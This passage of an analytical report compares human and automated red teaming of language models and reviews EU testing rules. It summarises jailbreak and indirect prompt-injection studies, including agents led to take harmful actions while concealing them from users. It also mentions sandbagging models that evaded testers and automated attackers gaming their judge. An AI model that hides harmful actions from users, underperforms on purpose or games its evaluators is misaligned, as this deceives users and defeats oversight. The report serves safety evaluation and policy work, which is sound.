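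The paper also claims that agents were more than 5,000 times as efficient as people on hard challenges. People took an average of 1,296.5 hours to solve the turtle challenge, while the models that solved it took less than 20 minutes. The human times were probably measured as in the Crucible study, from a user's first attempt to the successful one. The average, equal to 54 full days, would then include any breaks, even ones lasting weeks.

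The times for agents cover only successful runs, and each of the three models that solved turtle did so in one run out of ten. A fair comparison of speed would include each model's nine failed runs and, for people, count only the hours they spent working.

People also solved challenges that no agent solved, including one that 99 of 444 users completed. The agents may even have had help from published solutions, because they had internet access and almost all the challenges were public.

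These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do much better. Dheekonda and colleagues, who also work for Dreadnode, cited the Crucible and AIRTBench figures in 2026 as evidence for automation. The three papers share a company, some authors and a set of challenges, so they shouldn't be treated as independently confirming one another.

Wei and colleagues' learning-based study provides some independent support. In it, a program found almost four times as many failures in a small open-weight model as three human experts did with the same number of queries. Matching the number of queries arguably favours people, who can think for longer about each one.

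### Where people did better

Human testers have had their best results against systems whose defences had already resisted automated attacks. Li, Han and colleagues tested four defences for the small open-weight model Llama 3 8B in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024). Most of the team worked at Scale AI, which sells red teaming services. For each of 240 harmful requests, up to three experienced testers each had half an hour to get an answer.

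Against three of the defences, people's success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. People succeeded on 70% of requests against the fourth, a closed system whose developers had reported no successes for the automated attacks they tried.

However, the human testers could hold a conversation, while the automated attacks were limited to a single message. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one message. The study shows how much single-message testing missed in 2024, but we can't tell from it how much of the humans' advantage came from being allowed more than one message. Li and colleagues also urge caution about the comparison. Automated testers such as Petri now hold long conversations too.

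The study also found that the ranking of two defences depended on who attacked them. The closed system had looked stronger than one of the others in automated tests, but people found it easier to break. A company that chooses between safeguards using only automated tests could pick the one that is weaker against people. (The automated results for the closed system came from its developers' own tests, which makes the reversal less certain.)

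### A crowd against a search program

The closest comparison is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported almost no successful attacks. Automated attacks adapted to each defence were enough to get past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

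They also held a competition with more than 500 participants. In 29 scenarios, they compared the participants with a search program that used the same archive method as Rainbow Teaming and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite earlier attempts. The program could make up to 800 queries per scenario.

| Tester | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% (29 of 29) |
| Best person who tried every scenario | 75% (about 22) |
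| Search program | 69% (20) |
| The other two people who tried every scenario | Fewer than the program |

The crowd clearly beat the program, but the best individual tester beat it by only about two scenarios, and the program beat the other two testers. A company that can attract hundreds of participants should therefore expect them to find more than a single run of this program would, but a company that can hire only one tester can't assume the same of that person.

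Nasr and colleagues explain why even this comparison is difficult. Participants ranged from highly skilled to inexperienced, so an average would understate what a good attacker can do. An attempt takes a person much longer than it takes a program. Participants also put different amounts of effort into different scenarios, whereas the program had the same budget for each.

The crowd had many independent starts, while the program had only one. The program's results varied a lot between runs, so the researchers expect that several runs would have done much better. A run usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, which suggests that a tester with a budget of 800 queries should start the program several times instead of continuing one run.

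The program tried a wide range of strategies, but the researchers didn't notice any that were completely new. A program can evidently break a defence by recombining known ideas, which makes it useful for testing, but a developer who relied on it alone would depend on other people for new ideas.

### Public competitions

Competitions have continued with newer models and agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a 2025 competition that ran for about four weeks and covered 22 models, including some not yet released. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later one with 464 participants and about 272,000 attempts.

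Participants attempted indirect prompt injections, which counted as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and then gave the user no sign that anything was wrong. Attempts succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The prizes totalled $40,000, or about $4.60 for each of the 8,648 successful attacks. That is cheap for skilled work, but the figure excludes the organisers' costs and the unpaid time of participants who won nothing. A small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results, so a competition needs to attract such people.

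The number of successes rose steadily with the number of attempts throughout the competition. This could partly reflect participants reusing a few good ideas, since the researchers removed only exact duplicates, and some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. The steady rise therefore doesn't establish that the crowd still had many weaknesses left to find.

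The success rates also don't predict how often real attacks will succeed. Participants could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action to trigger, while a real attacker would usually know less. But participants had only one turn with the agent and couldn't adapt an attack partway through. The competition is good evidence that determined people can find failures in all these models, but it doesn't show whether a strong automated attacker would have found the same failures.

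### Attackers weaker than their targets

As target models improve, a tester who can break today's model may struggle with the next one. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) studied this with more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets. Models trained for safety often refuse to help with red teaming, so the researchers first trained 22 open-weight models to stop refusing. These models then used four attack methods that imitate human strategies, with up to 25 attempts per request.

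The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Models with higher scores were better attackers, and success fell quickly once the target scored higher than the attacker. For each target, the relationship roughly followed

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{success rate}) = k\,\big[\operatorname{logit}(a) - \operatorname{logit}(t)\big] + b,$$

where $a$ and $t$ are the exam scores of the attacker and target, and $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The median values were $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$.

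To forecast how effective human red teaming will be, Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a person would score 89.8% on the exam. With the median values, that person would succeed on about 64% of requests against a target that scores 80%, 31% against one that also scores 89.8%, and 11% against one that scores 95%. They conclude that human red teaming will become less effective as models surpass people.

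The forecast is much weaker evidence than the experiment, because the researchers didn't test any people. A multiple-choice exam doesn't measure persistence or cunning. People also learn from each success and apply the lesson elsewhere, which most of these automated attackers didn't do. The researchers acknowledge that new kinds of attack could also change the curve.

Other evidence casts doubt on whether capable targets are inherently harder to break. Like AISI, Dziemian and colleagues found little relationship between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was highly capable but the easiest model to attack. In Panfilov and colleagues' own data, four early Llama models were much more resistant than their exam scores predicted, probably because of their safety training. Newer models may resist attack mainly because developers have put more work into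 their safeguards, and the exam score may partly be a proxy for that work.

The evidence is stronger that better models make better attackers. Many automated attackers in the older comparisons, from 2022 to 2025, were small or dated models, so their results probably understate what automation can do now. Panfilov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kritz and colleagues as evidence that the best language-model attackers already performed about as well as experienced human red teamers.

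If a weak attacker finds nothing wrong with a strong target, that is little evidence that the target is safe. Developers should use the most capable attacker they can get, and repeat the tests on released products when a much stronger open-weight model appears. Getting a capable attacker is easier for a company that can remove the refusals from its own best model than for outside testers, who may have to use a weaker one.

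In tests of GPT-5.6, a much stronger target, OpenAI's automated search and AISI both found universal jailbreaks. They had different budgets and information, so their results can't show which method is better.

### Experts working with a program

A company can use both human and automated testers. The phone company's tester could invent a story that nearly works on the chat, then have a program try 500 versions of it. Mulla and colleagues recommend this division of labour, but the Crucible data don't show whether it works. Users who mixed manual and automated work solved 63.1% of cases, compared with 76.9% for those who only automated. Some people may have switched methods after getting stuck, so the gap doesn't show that mixing is worse.

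A small experiment with biology experts tested a combination more directly. *Beyond manual red teaming* (Clarke, 2026) describes ARES, a tool that the AI company Faculty developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Clarke leads AI safety at Faculty, so this is the developer's own account.

An expert gives ARES a topic. The program writes opening questions, plays a malicious user in conversations with the target model, and scores each conversation for risk. It then writes new questions based on the ones that led to high scores. The expert can sort the conversations by score and take over any of them at any point.

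Seven SecureBio experts tested two open-weight models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B, with ARES in one session and an ordinary chat window in another. Because the same people used both, differences in skill are less likely to explain the results than in the Crucible study. The researchers also varied the order of the sessions.

The experts generated hundreds of conversations with ARES, whereas they had a median of five per session by hand, although some of the manual conversations ran to 50 messages. Risk scores were generally higher with ARES, but the increase wasn't always statistically significant. The most consistent increase was in the models' apparent willingness to help with something dangerous.

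Part of this increase is expected because the expert sees more conversations. The worst of several hundred conversations will usually be worse than the worst of five, even if the model behaves the same way in both sessions. The tool is meant to help experts find dangerous replies in this way. But a developer shouldn't compare one model's score from an ARES session with another's from a manual session, because the tool itself could account for the difference.

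The experts still found manual work better for creative questions and subtle scientific judgement, and they had mixed views on whether to trust the automatic scores. Clarke reports that the bottleneck moves from producing conversations to analysing them. The experiment is promising, but it leaves out models with strong safeguards, which are the hardest to test, and Clarke lists whether the approach works on them as an open question.

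### Who does better at which task

Human and automated testers have not been compared directly on some tasks, including testing in different cultures. Gaikwad argues that translation can remove slang, political references and the mixing of languages, which may be essential to an attack. Yet Gaikwad also cites an automated method that found up to 195% more safety failures in multi-turn non-English conversations than in single English messages, though the longer conversations may account for some of the difference. Programs can evidently find many failures in other languages, so people who know the setting matter most for deciding what to look for and recognising a harmful reply.

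The table covers six kinds of work. "Firm" means that the conclusion would probably survive a fairer comparison.

| Task | Who does better | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the same tests | Programs | Firm. Erdem's 400 identical runs would be tedious and costly by hand, although people still had to check the logs for errors. |
| Trying variations of a known attack | Programs | Fairly firm. Wei and colleagues' equal-query test and the Crucible data agree, but both have serious limits. |
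| Finding a new kind of attack or harm | Probably people | Moderate for attacks, since Nasr and colleagues noticed no new strategy from their program. Weak for harms, because nobody has run the test that Gaikwad proposes. |
| Expert judgement | Depends on the question | Mixed. Clarke reports that experts did better on subtle points, but the best models outscored experts on AISI's questions about failed biology experiments. |
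| Understanding cultural context | Probably people who know the setting | Weak to moderate. English-centred tests clearly miss failures, but there is little direct comparison of local testers with programs. |
| Physical-world trials | People | Firm that they are needed. AISI used a real laboratory to check scores from language models, and uplift studies measure what human participants can do. |

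## Should rules reward hours, automation or results?

A regulator that wants companies to test their models thoroughly can set an *input-based rule*, which requires a certain amount of effort, such as engineering hours. It can also set an *outcome-based rule*, which requires a demonstrated result and lets the company choose the method. Or it can reward automation directly, for example by requiring a minimum number of automated tests. A December 2024 draft of the EU's Code of Practice proposed targets in engineering hours, but a draft published less than three months later dropped them.

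### Targets for engineering hours

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the Act is vague about how to do this, and the Code supplies the detail.

The European Commission announced the draft with the hours targets on 19 December 2024 (*Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024). *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) set out broad commitments, more specific measures, and key performance indicators (KPIs) with numerical targets. Measure 10.4, on elicitation, called for companies to match the best-known combination of techniques for the model or for comparable models. For the most severe risks, it also called for "roughly matching the elicitation efforts spent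 on their leading non-safety research projects".

Two KPIs set targets for engineering hours spent on elicitation, as a percentage of the hours on the company's largest internal non-safety project. The target was an average of 75% for evaluations of the highest risk tiers and 33% for lower tiers.

Measure 10.7 covered exploratory work, including open-ended red teaming. Under its own KPI, large companies were to spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety research. The KPI counted only the hours of internal staff, although the measure put special emphasis on the perspectives of civil society.

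The drafters described the KPIs as preliminary. They had also adopted the principle that the Code should avoid unnecessary proxy metrics and be hard to circumvent. Counting hours fits badly with that principle, since hours are a proxy for good testing. The same draft favoured an outcome-based approach to safeguards because a fixed list might become outdated or even counterproductive.

The wording of the elicitation targets also allowed very different readings. Suppose a company's largest product project takes 10,000 engineering hours, including 1,000 hours on prompts, scaffolds and other elicitation. The 75% target was 7,500 hours if the comparison was with the whole project, but only 750 if it was with the elicitation on that project, as the text of the measure suggests. The word "average" also left unclear whether a company with ten evaluations needed 7,500 hours in total or 7,500 hours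 for each.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, took the comparison to be with the whole project. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, he estimated that a big company with mature safety work would need at most three more employees to comply with the rules for advanced models, apart from the elicitation targets. Those targets would require many more, because a company's largest project might be training its next frontier model, with dozens or even hundreds of people. He concluded that companies would have to nearly double their engineering staff or drastically reduce their other work.

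That overstates the burden for most companies. If 200 of a company's 1,000 engineers work on its largest project, 75% of that effort equals 150 engineers, so the company would need at most 15% more engineers. It would have to double its staff only if almost everyone worked on one project, though even 150 engineers is an enormous elicitation team.

Brundage also objected to separating safety work from other work, because he thinks companies should blend the two. The separation would also have been hard to enforce. An engineer who builds a better scaffold for a coding product brings out more of the model's ability to hack, and the company could record those hours as either kind of work. The company could also lower its target by splitting its largest project in two.

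### Microsoft's objection

Microsoft made a different argument in a two-page paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*. Its German subsidiary sent the paper to Germany's economics ministry on 10 February 2025, according to Microsoft's entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025).

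Microsoft argued that requiring a fixed percentage of engineering hours could lock in current approaches to risk assessment. It said the Code should instead encourage rigorous new techniques, and automated tools for problems of scale such as red teaming. It also argued that more outcome-oriented rules would let companies choose the methods best suited to their models. The argument has four premises, some much better supported than others.

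The draft would have committed companies to a fixed share of hours, though its KPIs were provisional. Microsoft didn't specify which KPI it meant, and its mention of red teaming fits the 10% target for exploratory research at least as well as the elicitation targets. None of these targets required anyone to write attacks by hand.

Requiring a fixed share of hours would partly lock in current methods. The draft counted all engineering hours spent on elicitation, so time spent building a prompt optimiser or an automated attacker for an evaluation could have counted. But a team whose tool saved enough time would miss the target. Suppose the largest project took 10,000 hours and the target is 7,500. A team that automates so much of the work that it does an excellent job in 2,000 hours would fail, while a team that does 7,500 hours of weak work would pass.

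The same team could pass one year and fail the next. If it spends 6,000 hours building a tool and 1,500 using it, it meets the target. If it reuses the tool on the next model, it needs only 1,500 hours, reaches 15% and misses the target. The target would reward the team for building a new tool every year instead of keeping a good one.

Using a ratio reduces this problem somewhat. If automation halves product hours from 10,000 to 5,000 and evaluation hours from 7,500 to 3,750, the ratio is still 75%. The ratio falls only if the company automates testing faster than product development, which is what a policy to encourage automated testing should reward.

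Removing the target wouldn't necessarily lead companies to develop better methods. It ends a penalty for efficiency but doesn't give them a reason to be rigorous. A team that saves 5,500 hours can use them for harder tests, or its managers can move the engineers to a product. Microsoft's paper doesn't propose anything that would favour the harder tests. OpenAI and other companies have since invested heavily in automated testing, but they have their own reasons to do so, and nobody can tell what they would have done with the target in place.

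*A regulator can judge results instead.* Microsoft gave this premise the least support. Its paper doesn't identify a result that would show a company had elicited a model's abilities well, and a company that tests badly can easily produce a reassuring result. Microsoft also opposed one of the main ways to check. The draft called for companies to give outside evaluators enough time, engineering support and computing power, and "non-restrictive" access on request. Microsoft argued that this went far beyond existing norms.

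Two months later, Microsoft sent the ministry another paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which called for outside assessment to be optional. Microsoft noted that few experts can do this work and that standards for judging their tests are still developing. These difficulties are real, but without outside checks the regulator has to take a company's word for its results, which makes an outcome-based rule very weak. Microsoft did support some outside scrutiny, including independent research and bug bounties, which pay people who find and report flaws.

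Microsoft had therefore found a flaw in the hours target, which is a good reason to remove the number but a much weaker reason to rely on results alone.

### The final Code

The Commission released the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 11 March 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The draft had no KPIs. Its chairs had strengthened the reporting requirements instead, and told readers not to expect KPIs in the final Code. The draft dropped the targets for evaluation quality as well as those for hours. For example, the second draft had set a target for other people to reproduce half of the evaluations used for the highest risk tier.

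It isn't clear how much Microsoft's objection influenced this decision. The chairs had received 336 submissions on the second draft, and Brundage had publicly recommended scrapping the elicitation targets. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused technology companies more broadly of using structural advantages in the drafting process to weaken the Code.

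The final version of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice came out on 10 July 2025. Its testing requirements are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, where Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation and Appendix 3.4 covers staff and other resources.

| | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of elicitation | Match the best-known combination of techniques and the abilities of people likely to misuse the model | Use at least state-of-the-art techniques, and match both the people likely to misuse the model and its expected use |
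| Time | Enough for rigorous work | Enough to design or adapt, debug, run and analyse the evaluations; at least 20 business days is given as appropriate for most risks and methods |
| Staff and engineering | Appropriate budgets, with targets of 75% or 33% of the hours on the largest non-safety project | Adequate staffing, engineering budgets and support, with no ratio |
| Compute | Enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats | Enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats |

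The final text reverses the outcome for the two teams in the earlier example, at least on paper. The team that does excellent work in 2,000 hours can comply, while the team that does weak work for 7,500 hours can't, because its elicitation falls short of the state of the art. The regulator now has to tell good elicitation from weak, which is harder than counting hours.

The Code still includes inputs. Its only number for testing effort is 20 business days, which measures elapsed time instead of labour. A team whose program finishes in two days can spend the other 18 reading transcripts and checking the judge, so the example doesn't penalise automation as the hours ratio did. But it doesn't distinguish between one junior tester and a team of twenty. The outside testers of GPT-5.6's safeguards had about 25 business days, so the 20-day figure is realistic for a major release.

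Appendix 3.4 also lists indicative qualifications for evaluators, such as a PhD or three years of relevant work. In April, Microsoft had objected that such credentials favour one kind of assessor and that, in a large company, researchers may design an evaluation that engineers then run.

The Code takes no strong position on automation. One of its recitals, which explain its aims, recognises that companies may achieve equal or better safety by more efficient means, and calls for such innovations to count as advancing the state of the art. The second draft had a similar principle. The Code also gives automated evaluations as an example of the lighter checks that companies run between full assessments, and those checks don't have to meet the standards in Appendix 3. A company can automate its full assessment too, but it must show that the results are valid and reproducible.

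### Why a regulator might still count hours

Hours are easier to check than the quality of elicitation. An inspector can compare timesheets with payroll and project records, even if she knows little about prompts or scaffolds. She may disagree with the company about which hours count as elicitation, but she can at least tell if only two people worked on it for a week.

A minimum number of hours also protects against companies spending too little on evaluation. Suppose a thorough evaluation costs a company $2 million and prevents an expected $10 million of harm. If the company would bear only $1 million of that harm, it saves money by skipping the evaluation, but society is worse off. This is the usual economic argument for requiring safety work, and it applies even if no one at the company is careless.

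The comparison with a product team also made sense. If 50 engineers spend a year getting a model to do useful work, and two testers spend a month looking for its dangerous abilities, users will probably get more out of the model than the testers did. Under the second draft's ratio, the required testing effort would have grown automatically as companies put more effort into their products, so the regulator wouldn't have needed to update a fixed number.

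The best reason to look at effort, though, is that careless testing produces reassuring results. Suppose half of all models have a serious flaw, which a thorough team finds 90% of the time and a careless team 10% of the time, and neither team raises false alarms.

| Team | Chance of a clean report | Chance that a model with a clean report has the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 55% | 9% |
| Careless | 95% | 47% |

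If a regulator lets companies release any model with a clean report, the careless team gets its models approved much more often. The reports look identical, but nearly half of the models the careless team clears are flawed. Knowing how much effort went into each report would help the regulator tell them apart, if effort makes testers better at finding flaws.

More time sometimes helps, as with AISI's two weeks of work on a scaffold. But in AISI's sandbagging games, the team missed one of the two sandbaggers after 160 hours, and more hours of prompting would probably have helped much less than training the model on one correct solution to the right kind of task. A minimum number of hours can therefore exclude superficial efforts, but a high target gives little assurance about quality.

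### When one task counts and another doesn't

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies this problem in employment contracts where the employer can measure some of a worker's tasks but not others. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, for example, they may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Paying more for the measured task can then make the overall result worse.

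A simplified version of their model shows how this could happen in red teaming. Suppose a team divides its effort between running tests, $t_1$, which a regulator can count, and thinking about what to test and what the results mean, $t_2$, which it can't. The cost to the team is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}t_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_1t_2.$$

The last term makes each task more costly when the team does more of the other, because both take time and attention. The team already values each unit of either task at 6, through professional pride and the company's own interest in safety. The regulator adds a reward of $\alpha$ for each unit of $t_1$. The team keeps adding effort to each task until one more unit would cost as much as it is worth:

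$$t_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_2 = 6 + \alpha, \qquad t_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_1 = 6.$$

Solving these gives $t_1 = 4 + \tfrac{4}{3}\alpha$ and $t_2 = 4 - \tfrac{2}{3}\alpha$. The table assumes the value of the testing is $t_1 \times t_2$, because tests and thought are each useless without the other.

| Reward for running tests | Running tests | Thinking | Total effort | Value of the testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
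| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

A small reward improves the testing a little, but a large one ruins it. Total effort rises with each row of the table, so a regulator who looked only at effort would think the rule was a success.

Holmström and Milgrom also worked out how large the reward should be. If the regulator can measure $t_1$ perfectly, the best reward in their model is

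$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}},$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of slightly more of each task. The fraction is the amount of $t_2$ that the team gives up for each extra unit of $t_1$, which is one half in the example. If thinking is worth twice as much as running tests at the margin, the best reward is therefore zero, and if it is worth more than that, the regulator should discourage running tests. (This formula also takes account of the team's own costs, so it recommends a smaller reward than the one with the highest value in the table.) Errors in measuring $t_1$ reduce the best reward further.

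The EU's hours targets would have measured how much time a company spent on elicitation, but not how well it used that time. A target of 75% would have given the company a strong incentive to record hours, but no reason to put its best engineers on the work and some reason to use its cheapest ones.

Rewarding automation has the same problem. If a rule requires a million automated tests, a program can satisfy it overnight by rewording one question. If it requires a high share of automated tests, a company can comply by doing less manual testing. For example, a company with 9,000 automated tests and 1,000 manual ones has automated 90% of its tests. Cancelling 900 of the manual tests raises that share to about 99% without automating anything else. The second draft included one numerical target of this kind, for large companies to share three new evaluation tools with at least five other organisations.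 A company could have met most of that target by releasing one tool in three pieces.

Microsoft asked for rules that encourage automation, but it didn't propose counting automated tests. Outcome-based rules also fail if they reward the wrong outcome. A rule that rewards a low attack success rate encourages companies to use weak attackers, and one that rewards finding many failures encourages them to count the same failure several times. The automated attackers did something similar when they learned to repeat the questions their judge scored highly.

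The model depends on the two tasks competing for the team's time. If better tools make it easier to think about the results, the last term in the cost function becomes $-\tfrac{1}{2}t_1t_2$. Without a reward, the team puts 12 units into each task. With a reward of 3 for running tests, it puts 16 into running tests and 14 into thinking, so rewarding one task increases both. This is the most favourable case for subsidising automation.

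Real teams probably experience both effects, as the biology experts did when ARES wrote messages for them but left them with far more conversations to analyse. If the release date is fixed and no staff are added, running more tests probably leaves less time to think about the results. A regulator who wants to encourage automation should therefore also protect time for analysis, as the Code's 20 business days partly do.

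### Other requirements

A regulator has several options besides counting hours or tests. Each can encourage better testing, but a company could satisfy any of them without testing well.

| Requirement | What it rewards | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer tests of the testers | Finding weaknesses that somebody planted | Tune the testers to familiar kinds of weakness |
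| Effort curves | Continuing until extra effort stops raising the score | Choose a technique that levels off early |
| Compute budgets | Large searches | Run wasteful searches |
| Independent evaluators | Results that outsiders can confirm | Choose lenient evaluators or limit their access |
| Bounties | Beating the company's own result | Offer too little money to attract skilled people |

Known-answer tests deal most directly with misleading clean reports. If a regulator gave the two teams in the earlier example 20 models with planted flaws, the thorough team would find about 18 and the careless one about two. The regulator could then set a minimum detection rate that applies whether people or programs do the work. It would have to keep the planted flaws secret and replace them regularly.

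A compute target has almost the same flaw as an hours target. A company that had to match the GPU hours it used on its previous model would gain nothing from more efficient attackers, such as those OpenAI says it used on Astra. The final Code avoids this by requiring enough compute for long runs and repeated runs, without setting an amount.

Independent evaluators have less reason to want a clean result. Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's text requires companies to use them unless the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed, or the company can't find anyone qualified despite an early search. That search could be, for example, a public call open for 20 business days. Companies may not store or analyse what evaluators send to the model without the evaluators' express permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the next round of tests.

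The Code also gives outsiders rights after a model's release. An adequate number of independent evaluators must get free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These protections are substantial, but the company still sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, and those who hope for repeat business may be reluctant to embarrass a client. Each additional person with access to the least safeguarded version also adds a security risk.

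An advantage of bounties is that they pay outsiders to prove the company wrong. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tried a version of this for elicitation by opening two hacking competitions to teams that entered AI agents (Petrov and Volkov, 2025, *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*). The best AI teams finished in the top 5% of about 400 teams in one competition and the top 10% of about 8,000 in the other. Palisade paid a total of $7,500 in bounties.

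The competitions also showed how hard each challenge was for people. Petrov and Volkov estimated that the agents could reliably solve challenges that took a typical human participant up to an hour. That is a lot of information for $7,500, but that sum excludes the cost of running the competitions and the work of teams that won nothing. The results also came from 2025 models, which current models have surpassed.

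This approach suits hacking particularly well because a captured flag proves that an agent succeeded. A public bounty for biological weapons would be much harder to run, since a winning entry might itself be dangerous. A developer also can't safely give the public a version of its model that lacks safeguards. If nobody claims a bounty, the company's estimate may have been right, or the prize may just have been too small.

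Evidence from bounties and outside evaluators could also help set the *safety margin*, the allowance that the Code requires companies to make for errors in their risk assessments, including under-elicitation. The coding model solved 30 of 100 tasks with no help and 62 after careful elicitation. Suppose that outsiders could get it to solve 70, and that the regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that might solve 65.

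| | Careless company | Careful company |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own score | 30 | 62 |
| With a fixed margin of 10 | 40, so no extra safeguards | 72, so extra safeguards |
| With a margin equal to the outsiders' lead | 70, so extra safeguards | 70, so extra safeguards |

The fixed margin lets a company that tests badly avoid the extra safeguards, whereas it would gain nothing from weak elicitation if the margin were based on how far outsiders outscore it. A regulator wouldn't know the outsiders' score for a new model in advance, but could estimate the gap from the company's earlier models. This rule would work the same way however many hours the company spent and whether it used people or programs, but it would depend heavily on skilled outsiders having enough access to find the model's real limit.

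### Rules now in force

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to conduct and document adversarial testing, but it doesn't specify how many hours or tests, or how much automation.

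The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of questions on safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The recipients included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office called the requests "simple", though they were less simple than the word suggests. A request doesn't mean that a company has broken the rules, but if its answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself.

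The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models without relying on the companies' own accounts, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German technology site Heise. This could make it much more practical to enforce rules based on results. If the Commission's testers draw out a dangerous ability that a company missed, the Commission has direct evidence that the company's elicitation was poor, however many hours the company spent on it.

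Effort still matters under these rules. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, mentioned guidance for companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time to allow. Measure 8.2 of the Code also requires companies to give appropriate resources to the people responsible for managing risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret this part of the Code, says these resources include staff, money, information and computing power. Companies that haven't signed the Code, such as Meta, have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

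California relies more on disclosure. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how they use third parties to do so. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise the results of those assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't set a minimum amount of testing or require an independent audit, so a developer can comply while reporting that outsiders had little or no involvement. Readers can then decide how much weight to give the developer's conclusions.
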